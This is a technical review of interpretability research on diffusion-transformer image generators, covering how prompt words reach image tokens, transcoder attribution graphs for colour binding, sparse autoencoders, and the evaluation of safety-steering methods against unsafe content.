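The opposite direction made omissions more common, so the direction affects whether objects appear. But with six objects, a random direction achieved more than half of the improvement, possibly because a random change raises some attention scores and lowers others, and the exponential in the softmax makes the increases have a larger effect than the decreases. This fits the simpler explanation that the correction works partly by drawing attention to the neglected word.

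The effect depended on which word was changed. In 100 pictures with an omitted object, strengthening the signal in that object's word brought it back 70% of the time, compared with 14% when the researchers changed the signal in the words for objects already present. The correction sometimes produced several copies of an object.

It also helped with neglected attributes when the researchers applied it to both objects and their adjectives. FLUX.1's T2I-CompBench score rose from 0.50 to 0.58 for shapes and from 0.64 to 0.70 for textures, but barely changed for colours, from 0.79 to 0.80.

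### Which route carries what

In the Qwen-Image experiments, "identity" means the kind of object, such as an apple or a banana, while in the FLUX.2 experiments it means one particular person. Object identity passes through text positions, and a person's face mostly doesn't. These results don't conflict, because the kind of object is easy to put into words, unlike the identity of a particular person.

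Ge and colleagues make the same distinction, between properties that language can describe and details that depend on exact pixels. A plausible reason is that text tokens and the weights that process them started from representations of language, whereas reference tokens already contain the fine detail of a face, and image tokens can attend to those reference tokens directly. But a long enough description could capture many details of a face, so the limit may be the amount of information as much as its kind. The experiments don't separate the two.

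In two other models, FLUX.2 and the single-stream Krea-2-Turbo, template tokens also attract most of the image-to-text attention on GenEval prompts (92% and 67%), and copying heads had similar effects in both. In FLUX.2, however, the most attended token was often the word "that" in the system instruction, so a model doesn't need a particular marker for this role. The masking experiments that trace the object from the image into the template were run only on Qwen-Image.

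Other networks also seem to use spare tokens for information about the whole picture. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied generators that work directly on pixels and have register tokens for this purpose. Even without any information about what to draw, a model with registers produced more coherent objects than one without them.

The evidence that colour and style take one route and faces another comes from FLUX.2 [klein] 9B. Ge and colleagues consider Qwen-Image-Edit unsuitable for the same test because its text encoder sees the reference picture, so its text tokens contain reference content from the start. Researchers could still block its image tokens from either the text or the reference tokens and compare what disappears. In both editors, reference content can reach the result through the text tokens even when the instruction is harmless, so a filter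 that checks only the user's words would miss it.

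## How attributes reach the right object: features and circuits across denoising steps

Given the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the model has to apply red to the apple's image tokens but not to the cup's. Ge and colleagues couldn't examine this with their colour tests, which used only one object. Tracing a colour from its word to its image region requires finding out which activity in the network causes which.

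A sparse autoencoder can show that "red" is active in a text token at block 3 and in an image token at block 10, but not whether the text feature caused the image feature, because the MLPs between them are nonlinear. Mazur and colleagues therefore use transcoders in their method, DifFRACT, which links the transcoders' features into an attribution graph. Block numbers in this section start at 0.

### Transcoders

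A transcoder is a separate network that learns to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input, but with only a few of its units active at a time. If x is the MLP's input,

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that this feature adds to the token. Training minimizes the squared error divided by the variance of the MLP's output, plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero.

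Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders on FLUX.1 [schnell], one for the image stream and one for the text stream in each of blocks 0–15. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, four times the number of hidden units in the MLP. Depending on the block, an average of 82 to 605 features are active in an image token and 23 to 394 in a text token. The transcoders miss 4–30% of the variance in the image stream but only about 1% or less in the text stream. When transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs at once, the pictures kept their composition and object placement but differed in textures and small details.

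The features change with depth. At block 6, text features respond to phrases such as "crochet teddy bear", and image features to vertical edges or red areas. At block 12, some image features respond to bicycles, cat eyes, reflections and shadows. At block 18, most of the text features that the researchers examined respond to the end-of-text token or to the first word, whatever it is.

They suggest that the text tokens have by then passed most of their content to the image. That can't be the full explanation, because *SplitFlux* changed the object in every picture by swapping the text tokens in later blocks. A transcoder covers only what an MLP adds to a token. The word "cat" may remain in the token's residual stream even if the MLP at block 18 adds nothing to it.

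### Linking features into a graph

An attribution graph explains one target, such as the "red" feature in one image token at block 10 during one denoising step. Let h be the feature's strength before the ReLU. The researchers run the model once and store its activations. They then hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their stored values, and replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's active features plus the transcoder's error.

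In this frozen model, everything between an earlier feature and the target is addition and multiplication by constants. The target's strength is therefore a plain sum:

h = b + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + …

Here b collects the constant terms, and each A is the contribution of one source. A source can be an earlier feature, a transcoder's error, or one of the text or image tokens that entered the first block. For a feature,

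A = z · [(g ⊙ gate) · d]

where z is the source feature's strength, d is the direction it writes, and the gate is the one the block applies to its MLP output. The vector g states how much h would change if each number in the source token's residual stream increased by a small amount. In words, a contribution is the source's strength multiplied by how far its direction pushes the target after passing through the frozen network. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of product for models that read images and produce text.

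A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives g for every token and block. Joint attention carries values from text tokens to image tokens, so the pass also reaches the text stream, and the graph can connect a word's feature to a feature in the image.

Suppose the prompt is "a white stop sign" and the target is the red feature. The text feature for stop signs has strength 3 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and the one for white has strength 2 and direction (−0.8, −0.6). For simplicity, both have g = (2, 1) and a gate of (0.5, 1), so g ⊙ gate = (1, 1). The stop-sign feature contributes 3 × 1.4 = 4.2, and the white feature contributes 2 × (−1.4) = −2.8. With a constant of −1, h is 0.4, so the red feature is active even though the prompt describes a white sign. Without the stop-sign feature, h would be −3.8 and the ReLU would set it to zero.

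Negative contributions like that of "white" are informative. In the experiment described earlier, the text feature that suppressed cats in pictures of dogs stood out because of its negative links to cat features.

Each source has sources of its own, so the procedure repeats with the most influential ones as targets, for up to 1,000 backward passes. One graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100 graphics card and typically contains about 10,000 vertices if its target is in the image stream. To make the graph readable, the researchers add up the contributions of the same feature at different tokens. They then keep the features that account for 80% of the influence in each stream, and the links that account for 98% of what remains.

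The median graph still has 310 vertices and 16,297 links, so people have to pick out the interesting parts. Mazur and colleagues inspected 50–100 vertices in each of about 150 graphs, looking for patterns they could test. Their examples therefore show what the method can find, but not how often a graph leads to a correct explanation.

### From text to image in four steps

To see how the computation changes during generation, the researchers traced 20 image features at each of FLUX.1 [schnell]'s four steps. They then repeated the analysis on two other models at similar noise levels. The table shows the average share of attribution that came from the text stream:

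| Noise level | FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The two FLUX models are almost identical in the later half of denoising. FLUX.1 [dev] starts lower because six of its 20 features were barely active at the beginning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium shifts in the same direction, but less far. At its last measured noise level, 17.2% of the attribution still comes directly from the text tokens that entered the first block, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models. The reason for this slower shift is unclear, because the model also uses classifier-free guidance, has a different depth, and has graphs that predict the effects of changes less accurately.

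The prompt may still matter at the end, even though the text share is low, because each graph covers only a single step. If the word "red" colours an apple in the first step, the latent carries that red into the next step, where it counts as image content. The image share also has to be low at first, because the image tokens contain only noise.

The earlier experiment by Mazur and colleagues confirms this timing. Multiplying the text features for "cat" by −30 removed the cat only when done in the first two steps. The experiment used 12 prompts with three seeds each. In a single example with a watercolour painting, changing the style's text features also worked only in the early steps.

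"Suppressing" a feature in these experiments usually means multiplying it by −30, which reverses it and makes it many times stronger. This is a far larger change than switching it off. A successful suppression therefore shows that reversing the feature can remove the cat from the image, but the cat might have remained if the feature had only been switched off. The failure in the late steps is more convincing because even such a large change had no visible effect.

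The result also fits the experiment on Qwen-Image, where removing many of the heads that attend to the prompt did little harm during the last 80% of steps. However, different attributes may settle at different times. Of the image features the researchers describe at block 6 of FLUX.1 [schnell], those for colours were most active in the first two steps, and those for edges and other geometry were most active in the last two.

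### The same words in a different order

One pair of graphs comes close to the test of attribute binding proposed earlier, which uses two prompts with the same words in different pairings. The first prompt was "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", and the second swapped the house and the car. The target of both graphs was a red feature in the image stream at block 9. The graph for the first prompt included three text features for "left" and none for "right", and the graph for the second showed the reverse.

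The "left" features were active on the whole phrase "red house on the left", and the "right" features on "red house on the right". So by block 7, the text tokens contained information about which side the red house was on. This information may have come from T5, since FLUX.1 depends on T5 for word order, but the graph starts after T5 and can't confirm this.

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers generated pictures from 16 such prompts with five seeds each. Multiplying the "right" features by 10 and the "left" features by −10 put the red object in the right half of the picture in 85% of cases. Multiplying only the "left" features by −10 did so in 39%. When the researchers strengthened the "left" features and reversed the "right" ones, the composition stayed the same in 97.5% of cases, as expected for an object that was already on the left.

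The paired change works only within a narrow range. With factors of 3 and −3 almost nothing happened, and with 30 and −30 most pictures became unrecognisable. In the published example, both the house and the car ended up on the right after the paired change. Multiplying only the "left" features by −30 mirrored the composition in that example, swapping the two objects, and in the larger test it moved the red object to the right in 78% of cases. These text features clearly influence where objects go. The mirrored pictures suggest that they also help pair each object with its position, but the reported rates count only the position of the red object, so it is unknown how often the two objects swapped. The researchers found no clear features for position in the image stream.

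### A white stop sign

When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one. The wrong colour comes from the object's own name rather than from confusion with another object, since the prompt mentions nothing red.

At block 10, the image stream has a feature that is active on red areas of any object. Its graph shows three sources in the text stream: words for red, words for related colours such as orange, and words for things that are typically red, such as tomatoes. In "a white stop sign", features on the words "stop sign" increase the red feature's activation, and those for "white" decrease it. The sign comes out red when the increase is larger than the decrease.

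Mazur and colleagues tried to correct this on three prompts, one each for a white stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds per prompt. Without intervention, 16.7% of the pictures had the right colour. Suppressing the red image feature fixed only a minority. When they also suppressed three text features from that feature's graph, between 26 and 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt had the requested colour.

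That comparison was unfair because one intervention changed four features and the other changed only one. The researchers therefore ran a larger test with eight prompts and 30 seeds per prompt. They always changed the red feature and three others, and varied only how they chose those three. All changes used a factor of −80. One annotator judged the images without knowing how the features had been chosen.

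| Features changed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Red feature and the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Red feature and the three most often active alongside it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
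| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph beats co-activation, which selects features that tend to be active together with the red one, by 5.4 points on the requested colour, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The gap in destroyed objects was significant at 7.9 points, but it shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant when a vision-language model judged the same pictures.

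Nearly all of the damage from the graph's features came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate". The features destroyed the object in all 30 pictures for that prompt and in about three of the other 210. Redness may be so central to what makes a strawberry recognisable that removing the association also removes the fruit. With only eight prompts, one difficult prompt can change the ranking of the methods.

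The replications favour the graph more clearly. They include only pictures that were red before the intervention, and the vision-language model was the only judge.

| Model | Requested colour: graph | Requested colour: co-activation | Destroyed: graph | Destroyed: co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 79.3% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 81.9% | 62.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
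| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 65.7% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

Together, the tests suggest that associations in the text stream help cause the wrong colour, but they don't establish the exact path in the graph. The altered text tokens also pass into FLUX.1's single-stream blocks, so part of the correction may happen there without involving the red feature at block 10.

Associations can also affect whether an object is recognisable. In the graph for "a baseball bat on a table", some influential text features usually respond to words such as "batter" and "glove". Annotators judged that suppressing these features left a bat-shaped object that was no longer recognisable as a bat in 87.5% of pictures. The vision-language model's figure was only 37.5%, because it still classified many of the plain sticks as bats. Suppressing the features for "baseball bat" itself more often replaced or removed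 the object.

### Colour leakage between two objects

In colour leakage, one object's colour appears on another. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", Mazur and colleagues traced the blue feature in the image stream back to its sources. Besides the expected sources, they found a few text features for red, which contributed 10 to 100 times less than the main ones. They suspected that these red features caused the leakage.

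Multiplying the red features by 100 turned the cup red for three of five seeds. For the other two, the features weren't in the graph, and the background turned red while the cup stayed blue. In a larger test with 16 prompts and five seeds per prompt, multiplying the features by 30 turned the blue object red in 25% of pictures and the surroundings red in 62.5%.

The experiment shows that these features can turn a blue object red, but it created the leakage artificially, so the causal direction is less clear than the researchers consider it. A more informative test would use images in which the cup came out red without intervention and check whether weakening the same features makes it blue. The high rate of red surroundings is also a reason for doubt, because strengthening almost any feature for red might spread the colour around. A control with red features from outside the graph could settle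 that.

Turning a red apple blue took two interventions at once. For the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", suppressing the red features alone mostly produced a green apple, and strengthening blue features alone had no visible effect. Doing both produced a blue apple for three of five seeds, but the researchers didn't repeat this on more prompts.

### Requests that stay in the text

Sometimes the text stream represents a request that barely affects the picture. In the prompt "a room without a cat", a text feature for emptiness is active on "without". Multiplying this and related features by 30 raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat every time.

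The prompt "a bicycle with square wheels" failed in a similar way. The text feature for roundness was much weaker than in a prompt for round wheels, but the wheels came out round even when researchers suppressed the feature further. Strengthening image-stream features for angular shapes only added square outlines around the round wheels.

Number features only partly control how many objects the model draws. When prompted for five objects, FLUX.1 [schnell] produced 5.31 on average. Strengthening the features for "three" lowered the average to 4.33, and strengthening those for "seven" raised it to 8.05. Strengthening the features for "five" raised it to 6.44, further from the requested number. The features seem to distinguish more from fewer better than they specify an exact count. This may be partly because features for several neighbouring numbers were active at once, as in the graph for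 "five apples".

### How much of the computation a graph covers

Because the method freezes the attention weights, an attribution graph can show that information about blue moved from a word to the cup's image tokens, but not why those tokens attended to "blue" more than to "red". This is a serious gap for studying attribute binding. In the small models that Wang and colleagues trained, an attention head that connected each object's image tokens with the right word was a central part of the solution, and an attribution graph would not explain how that head matched them.

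The graphs also end before FLUX.1's 38 single-stream blocks. These seemed to be the most important part of the model in *SplitFlux*, where the prompts given to them determined both object and colour. Covering them would require 38 more transcoders, which Mazur and colleagues lacked the resources to train.

A typical graph leaves much unexplained, even within the blocks it covers. For image targets, features account for 46% of the target's strength after subtracting the constant terms. Error terms account for 30%, combining the transcoders' mistakes with features left unexpanded when the search ran out of time. The original text and image tokens supply 12%, and thresholds and pruning remove the rest. For text targets, features account for 84%.

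The researchers also checked the graphs against the original network by removing one feature at a time and comparing the changes in other features with the graph's predictions. The median rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets. The graphs therefore identify strong influences fairly well but are unreliable about any single weak link. This weakens the explanation of colour leakage in particular, because the suspected features contributed far less than the main ones.

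### Sparse autoencoders on FLUX

An autoencoder reconstructs activations without modeling the computation that produced them, so it can be applied to the residual stream at any depth, including in the single-stream blocks. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained general-purpose autoencoders on the image tokens of FLUX.1 [schnell]. They used 256-by-256-pixel images generated in a single step and focused on the last double-stream block.

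At first, more than 99% of the autoencoder's features were dead, meaning that they were almost never active. This happened because most of the variance in the activations lies in a few dozen directions. If one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, an autoencoder can ignore the second with little increase in reconstruction error, even if that direction distinguishes a hat from a face. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had the same variance reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%.

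To measure how understandable the features were, Shabalin and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, describe each feature from the pictures that activated it most, then judge whether other pictures matched the description. The autoencoder's features generally scored better than single units in FLUX.1's MLPs. Another kind of dictionary, made of activations from the training data, scored about as well as the autoencoder. But its features tended to represent colours and textures, while the autoencoder's tended to represent objects such as hats and faces. The score doesn't capture this difference, which matters for studying concepts.

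Adding a feature's direction to a region of the image often produced the expected effect, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. A feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect on the one for "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature late in the network has little influence unless earlier layers have prepared a suitable image. This is consistent with Mazur and colleagues' finding that blue features had no effect on the red apple until the researchers suppressed red.

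Mazur and colleagues also compared transcoders with autoencoders of the same design at blocks 6, 12 and 18. With the same number of active features, the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output about as accurately as the autoencoders, or slightly better. The transcoders therefore made it possible to trace causes through the MLPs without losing accuracy.

### Features that take the denoising step into account

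Activations change during generation, so a dictionary from one step may not suit another. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) reused a dictionary trained at a single step. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) instead scaled and shifted the activations according to the noise level before passing them to the autoencoder. In tests on PixArt-α, which uses cross-attention, the gain was small. On new data, the average cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations rose from 0.935 to 0.944, and from 0.962 to 0.964 when training used a random sample of the tokens.

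Transcoders need the noise level more in the text stream than in the image stream. Without it, Mazur and colleagues' image transcoders at blocks 6 and 12 worked about as well as before, but the text transcoder at block 6 made twice the error, and the one at block 12 needed 109 active features instead of 23 for the same accuracy. This may be because the text tokens enter every step unchanged, so much of the difference between steps comes from modulation. Modulation scales and shifts the activations, and a second scaling and shifting can largely undo it.

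A dictionary that knows the noise level still describes each step separately. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained one autoencoder on whole sequences of activations, taken at six points of a 50-step run. Much of what is present at one point is predictable from the point before, so they subtract the prediction and keep only the remainder:

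rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ · aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

If an activation has the values 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and each value is predicted to equal the previous one, the remainders are 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 and 0. A feature can then mark when something new appears without also having to represent it afterward.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this method explained 31% of the variance in the remainders, compared with 18% for an autoencoder trained on the raw sequences. It was worse at reconstructing the activations themselves (47% against 58%). Yeung and colleagues also switched the prompt partway through generation and report that the features showed when the switch happened. A dictionary like this could show at which step a colour enters an image token, but they tested theirs on a U-Net and on a diffusion transformer without a separate text stream.

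## Where unsafe content is represented: blocks, heads and routes

Researchers have proposed intervening at three scales to stop an image generator from producing nudity or gore: a kind of block, a set of attention heads, and a route by which content reaches the image tokens. They measure success with an unsafe-generation rate, but calculate it in different ways.

### What the classifiers count

The usual tool for detecting sexual content is NudeNet, which looks for body parts and gives each detection a confidence between 0 and 1. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, count a picture as unsafe if either NudeNet or a broader classifier, Q16, flags it. Q16 compares CLIP's vector for the picture with a fixed set of stored vectors, one of which represents safe content, and flags the picture unless the safe vector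 is the closest match.

Their main test set is I2P, which has 4,703 prompts about self-harm, hate, illegal activity, shocking content, violence, harassment and sex. They generate ten pictures for each prompt and report the share of flagged pictures and the share of prompts with at least one flagged picture.

*SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts only NudeNet's explicit labels. *What Concepts Lie Within?* also counts bellies, armpits and feet, and reports its results as a percentage of the unmodified model's.

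| | Rule for sexual content | Minimum NudeNet confidence | What the rate means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | NudeNet or Q16 | 0.6 | Share of pictures, and share of prompts |
| Yang and colleagues | NudeNet, explicit labels only | 0.65 | Share of pictures |
| *What Concepts Lie Within?* | NudeNet, including bellies, armpits and feet | 0.7 | Percentage of the unmodified model's count |

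These choices greatly affect the reported rates. For unmodified FLUX.1 [dev] on I2P's sexual prompts, Yang and colleagues report a rate of 10.3%, while Xue and colleagues report 16.5% of pictures and 44.6% of prompts. The two teams also used different selections of prompts and different picture sizes (1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 256 by 256).

In *What Concepts Lie Within?*, an intervention on 100 sexual prompts reduced the count of detected sexual content to 45.9% of its original value. The count seems to be of body parts rather than pictures, because the published percentages are all multiples of 1/111. If so, the unmodified model's pictures had 111 detections, of which 49 were bellies, armpits or feet. After the intervention, 51 remained, including 27 bellies and armpits. Without these three categories, the count falls from 62 to 24, or to 39% of its original value. Three people also rated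 the pictures from 1 (not sexual) to 5 (explicit), and their average rating fell from 3.70 to 2.39.

A low rate can also mean that the classifiers don't detect the harm. They flagged only 2.85% of the pictures FLUX.1 [dev] generated from another test set's prompts for legal opinions, but it is hard to say what would make such a picture unsafe. Xue and colleagues warn against treating such figures as evidence of safety.

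### SafeDIG: steering at three places

SafeDIG, a method from Xue and colleagues, steers activations at one place in the model. The researchers associate each candidate place with a stage of generation: the text encoder with the meaning of the prompt, the double-stream blocks with "cross-modal binding" (the attachment of harmful concepts to the picture), and the single-stream blocks with rendering.

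To find out what distinguishes safe from harmful activations, they write a safe counterpart for each harmful prompt. The new prompt replaces the harmful action or attribute but keeps the subject, scene, style, lighting and viewpoint. They discard a pair if the rewriting changes anything else important. They then run both prompts, record the activations at the same place and subtract:

Δa = a_safe − a_harmful

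Suppose an activation has four numbers, for "person", "beach", "clothed" and "unclothed". The safe prompt gives (1, 1, 1, 0) and the harmful one (1, 1, 0, 1), so their difference Δa is (0, 0, 1, −1). The person and the beach cancel here, but in a real model they cancel only partly, because the two pictures can differ in pose and composition. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the difference as an empirical signal rather than a perfectly isolated safety direction.

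They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, using up to 900 stored samples per place and leaving out one of the seven categories. In a second stage, called transfer, they adapt it to the missing category. They freeze the encoder, which determines the features, and retrain only the decoder on at most a few hundred examples.

There is no paired prompt during ordinary generation, so the autoencoder receives the activation a itself. SafeDIG can change it in two ways:

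Blend: a′ = (1 − β)·a + β·â

Repel: a′ = a − γ·(â_harm − a)

Here â is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, and â_harm is a reconstruction from only the features that the researchers marked as harmful. Blending moves the activation towards â, by 20% in the default setting for FLUX.1 [dev].

Despite its name, the second formula weakens the harmful part only indirectly, by enlarging the rest of the activation. Suppose the activation is the sum of a harmful part h and a remainder r, and the autoencoder reconstructs h perfectly. The result is then h + (1 + γ)·r, so h stays the same size while r grows. If h has length 2, r has length 1 and γ = 0.5, the ratio of h to r falls from 2 to 1.33. This weakens h in the next block because normalisation preserves only the proportions.

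The autoencoder was trained on differences between activations, but both formulas apply it to complete activations, which contain all the content that the subtraction was meant to cancel. It may reconstruct these poorly, so some of the reduction in unsafe pictures could come from a general disturbance of the network. An autoencoder trained on pairs of harmless prompts would be a useful control.

### The evidence for the middle of the network

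The table shows the overall rates on I2P for FLUX.1 [dev]. "Held out" means that the first stage of training excluded that category.

| Place steered | Pictures, sex held out | Prompts, sex held out | Pictures, violence held out | Prompts, violence held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.74% | 53.97% | 24.74% | 53.97% |
| Text encoder | 19.74% | 56.25% | 20.34% | 54.42% |
| Text encoder, after transfer | 20.51% | 56.03% | 19.41% | 54.75% |
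| Double-stream block | 24.25% | 60.69% | 19.17% | 55.07% |
| Double-stream block, after transfer | 18.93% | 54.28% | 18.84% | 53.26% |
| Single-stream block | 21.76% | 57.58% | 22.26% | 56.63% |
| Single-stream block, after transfer | 24.40% | 60.11% | 28.51% | 66.79% |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the middle of the network is the best place to steer, because harmful concepts have reached the image by then but have not yet merged with its visual details. Their figures can be compared because every row uses the same prompts, classifiers and number of images. After transfer, the double-stream block does have the lowest rate of unsafe images, whichever category they held out.

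The rates by prompt are much less favourable. With sexual content held out, steering the double-stream block left 54.28% of prompts with an unsafe picture, compared with 53.97% for the unmodified model. The difference is about 15 prompts, so steering had practically no effect by this measure. At the other two places, the rate went up.

The share of pictures that are unsafe can fall while the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe picture rises. Suppose two prompts are each used to make ten pictures, and the first produces eight unsafe pictures while the second produces none. The shares are 40% of pictures and 50% of prompts. If steering changes the counts to three and one, the shares become 20% of pictures and 100% of prompts.

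False alarms also inflate the rate by prompt. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pictures, about 40% of harmless prompts would have at least one flagged picture out of ten. Steering that slightly distorts many pictures could therefore raise this rate without producing more harmful content. The rate by prompt is still the more relevant one for a user who can try a prompt ten times.

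Without transfer, the ranking of the places depends on which category was held out. The double-stream block ranked worst by both measures when sexual content was held out, but best by picture when violence was held out. Its rate by picture differed by 5.1 percentage points between the two experiments, more than three times its 1.6-point lead over the text encoder after transfer in the first experiment. That lead could therefore easily depend on details of training.

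The comparison is also uneven because steering altered the pictures more at some places than at others. Xue and colleagues report an FID, which here measures that change, of 1.44 for the text encoder, 6.36 for the double-stream block and 11.89 for the single-stream block, all after transfer. Steering the text encoder gave a reduction of 4.2 points by picture, compared with 5.8 for the double-stream block, while changing the pictures far less. A fairer test would adjust the steering strength at each place until the pictures changed equally.

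### What the three labels cover

For FLUX.1 [dev], Xue and colleagues steered the last of the 19 double-stream blocks and the last of the 38 single-stream blocks. Their experiment therefore compares these two blocks and a text encoder, and doesn't cover the 37 single-stream blocks in between. The last double-stream block is also unusual, because in earlier studies skipping it did more damage than skipping its neighbours.

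Only the final projection to velocities follows the last single-stream block. Any error that steering introduces there goes straight into the latent, whereas later blocks can partly correct an error from block 18. This could explain the poor results without assuming that the block specialises in rendering. The rendering label also fits badly with SplitFlux, where the text given to the first ten single-stream blocks determined which object appeared.

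All 38 blocks in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large are double-stream, and Xue and colleagues steer the second-to-last one. This block has the double-stream weights associated with "binding", but its depth places it in the "rendering" stage.

They chose the labels before the experiments and didn't test them separately. They state in their limitations that they did not trace the effect to attention, MLPs, token types or denoising steps. For FLUX.1 [dev], they recorded the first of a double-stream block's two outputs but don't specify whether it contains text or image tokens, which is important for a claim about cross-modal binding.

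### A cosine called binding

SafeDIG ranks the candidate places before training any autoencoders. The ranking adds up scores for meaning, binding and stability, then subtracts a cost for computation. The binding score at a given place is

S_bind = average of cos(φ(Δa), x̄)

where φ is a fixed projection that brings the activation difference to the right length, and x̄ is the average of the image tokens' vectors. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

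This score measures whether the safe-minus-harmful direction resembles the whole image. Averaging the image tokens discards their positions, so the score can't show which region contains the harmful content. It also doesn't test whether changing a text token changes an image token, which is what cross-modal binding means here. The resemblance is also hard to interpret, because φ projects the activations without having learned which of their directions correspond to those in the image vectors.

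The complete system lowered the overall rate on FLUX.1 [dev] to 11.51% of pictures and 38.01% of prompts, much lower than in any row of the table. A version with only the ranking, without the transferred autoencoder, reached 16.86% and 46.46%. Both rates are still lower than those from steering at any of the three places, even though a procedure for choosing a place shouldn't change any pictures by itself.

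A possible explanation is in an appendix, where Xue and colleagues describe a score that compares the user's prompt with a list of harmful concepts, and mention a rule to allow, detoxify or drop the prompt. If the complete system uses this rule, part of its success comes from screening prompts, and that part is not evidence about where the network represents unsafe content.

### Unsafe subspaces in single heads

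FLUX.1 [dev] has 1,368 attention heads, and a block may contain only a few that matter for a given concept. Yang and colleagues search for these heads by examining each head's queries and keys, which are vectors of 128 numbers. They generate prompts that combine an explicit subject with various scenes and styles, and collect 1,000 vectors per head from the subject's text tokens.

Let the matrix M contain a head's vectors as columns. Singular value decomposition writes it as

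M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, arranged so that the first accounts for as much of the vectors' total squared length as possible, the second for as much of the rest as possible, and so on. Yang and colleagues keep the first r columns, U_r, and call the space they span the head's unsafe subspace. The risk score of a new query or key q is the share of its squared length that lies in this subspace:

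risk(q) = ‖U_r U_rᵀ q‖² / ‖q‖²

For example, if a head has three numbers per vector and its unsafe subspace is the first axis, the vector (3, 1, 0) has a risk score of 9/10 = 0.9, and (1, 2, 2) has a score of 1/9 = 0.11. In a real head with 128 numbers per vector, a five-dimensional subspace would contain only about 4% of a random vector's squared length, so a high score is unlikely by chance.

To select heads, they compare the share of vectors with a risk score above 0.7 in unsafe and safe prompts:

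difference = share above 0.7 in unsafe prompts − share above 0.7 in safe prompts

They keep a head if the difference is at least 0.5. For example, they would keep a head in which 80% of unsafe vectors and 20% of safe ones exceed 0.7, because the difference is 0.6.

This rule can miss heads that distinguish the two kinds of prompt well, because the decomposition finds what the unsafe vectors have in common, and safe vectors may share it. Suppose every unsafe vector in a head is (5, 1) and every safe one is (5, −1). The main unsafe direction is then (5, 1), and the safe vectors have a risk score of 0.85. All the vectors score above 0.7, so the head fails the test, even though the sign of the second number perfectly separates safe vectors from unsafe ones.

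The rule might also select heads that respond to people in general rather than to unsafe content, if the unsafe prompts describe bodies and many of the safe ones describe landscapes or objects. Pairs of prompts that differ only in clothing, like those in SafeDIG, would make the selection more specific.

Yang and colleagues map the heads selected for nudity but don't summarise their locations as a range of blocks. They also show that in the single-stream blocks, image tokens in the unsafe regions of a picture get high risk scores even from subspaces built from text tokens alone. Text and image tokens therefore seem to use related directions for nudity once they share weights, although the evidence consists of example pictures.

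### Rotating the unsafe part

Yang and colleagues next test whether changing these heads affects the generated image. They split each query and key into the part inside the unsafe subspace and the rest, and rotate only the first part, by an angle proportional to the vector's risk score. If the full rotation is 60 degrees, a vector with a score of 0.9 turns by 54 degrees and one with a score of 0.1 by 6 degrees. They train the rotations to change the predicted velocity as much as possible on unsafe prompts and as little as possible on ordinary captions.

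The rotation preserves a vector's length and keeps its unsafe part in the same subspace, so it doesn't delete anything. Since the value vectors are unchanged, the method interferes with how tokens attend to unsafe content rather than with the content itself.

The table compares the learned rotations on FLUX.1 [dev] with random ones. The figures for blood and Van Gogh's style come from using CLIP to compare the pictures with a short description.

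| Concept | Unmodified | Random rotations | Learned rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, I2P | 10.3% | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| Nudity, Yang and colleagues' own prompts | 38.8% | 35.2% | 15.4% |
| Blood | 68.1% | 26.0% | 15.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | 76.7% | 24.6% | 19.2% |

For nudity, random rotations had little effect on the researchers' own prompts, so the effect of the learned rotations was specific to them. However, the training prompts came from the same set. On I2P, a more independent test, the learned rotations lowered the nudity rate by 3.3 percentage points and the random ones by 1.4. With 854 prompts, that difference is about 16 pictures if each prompt produced one.

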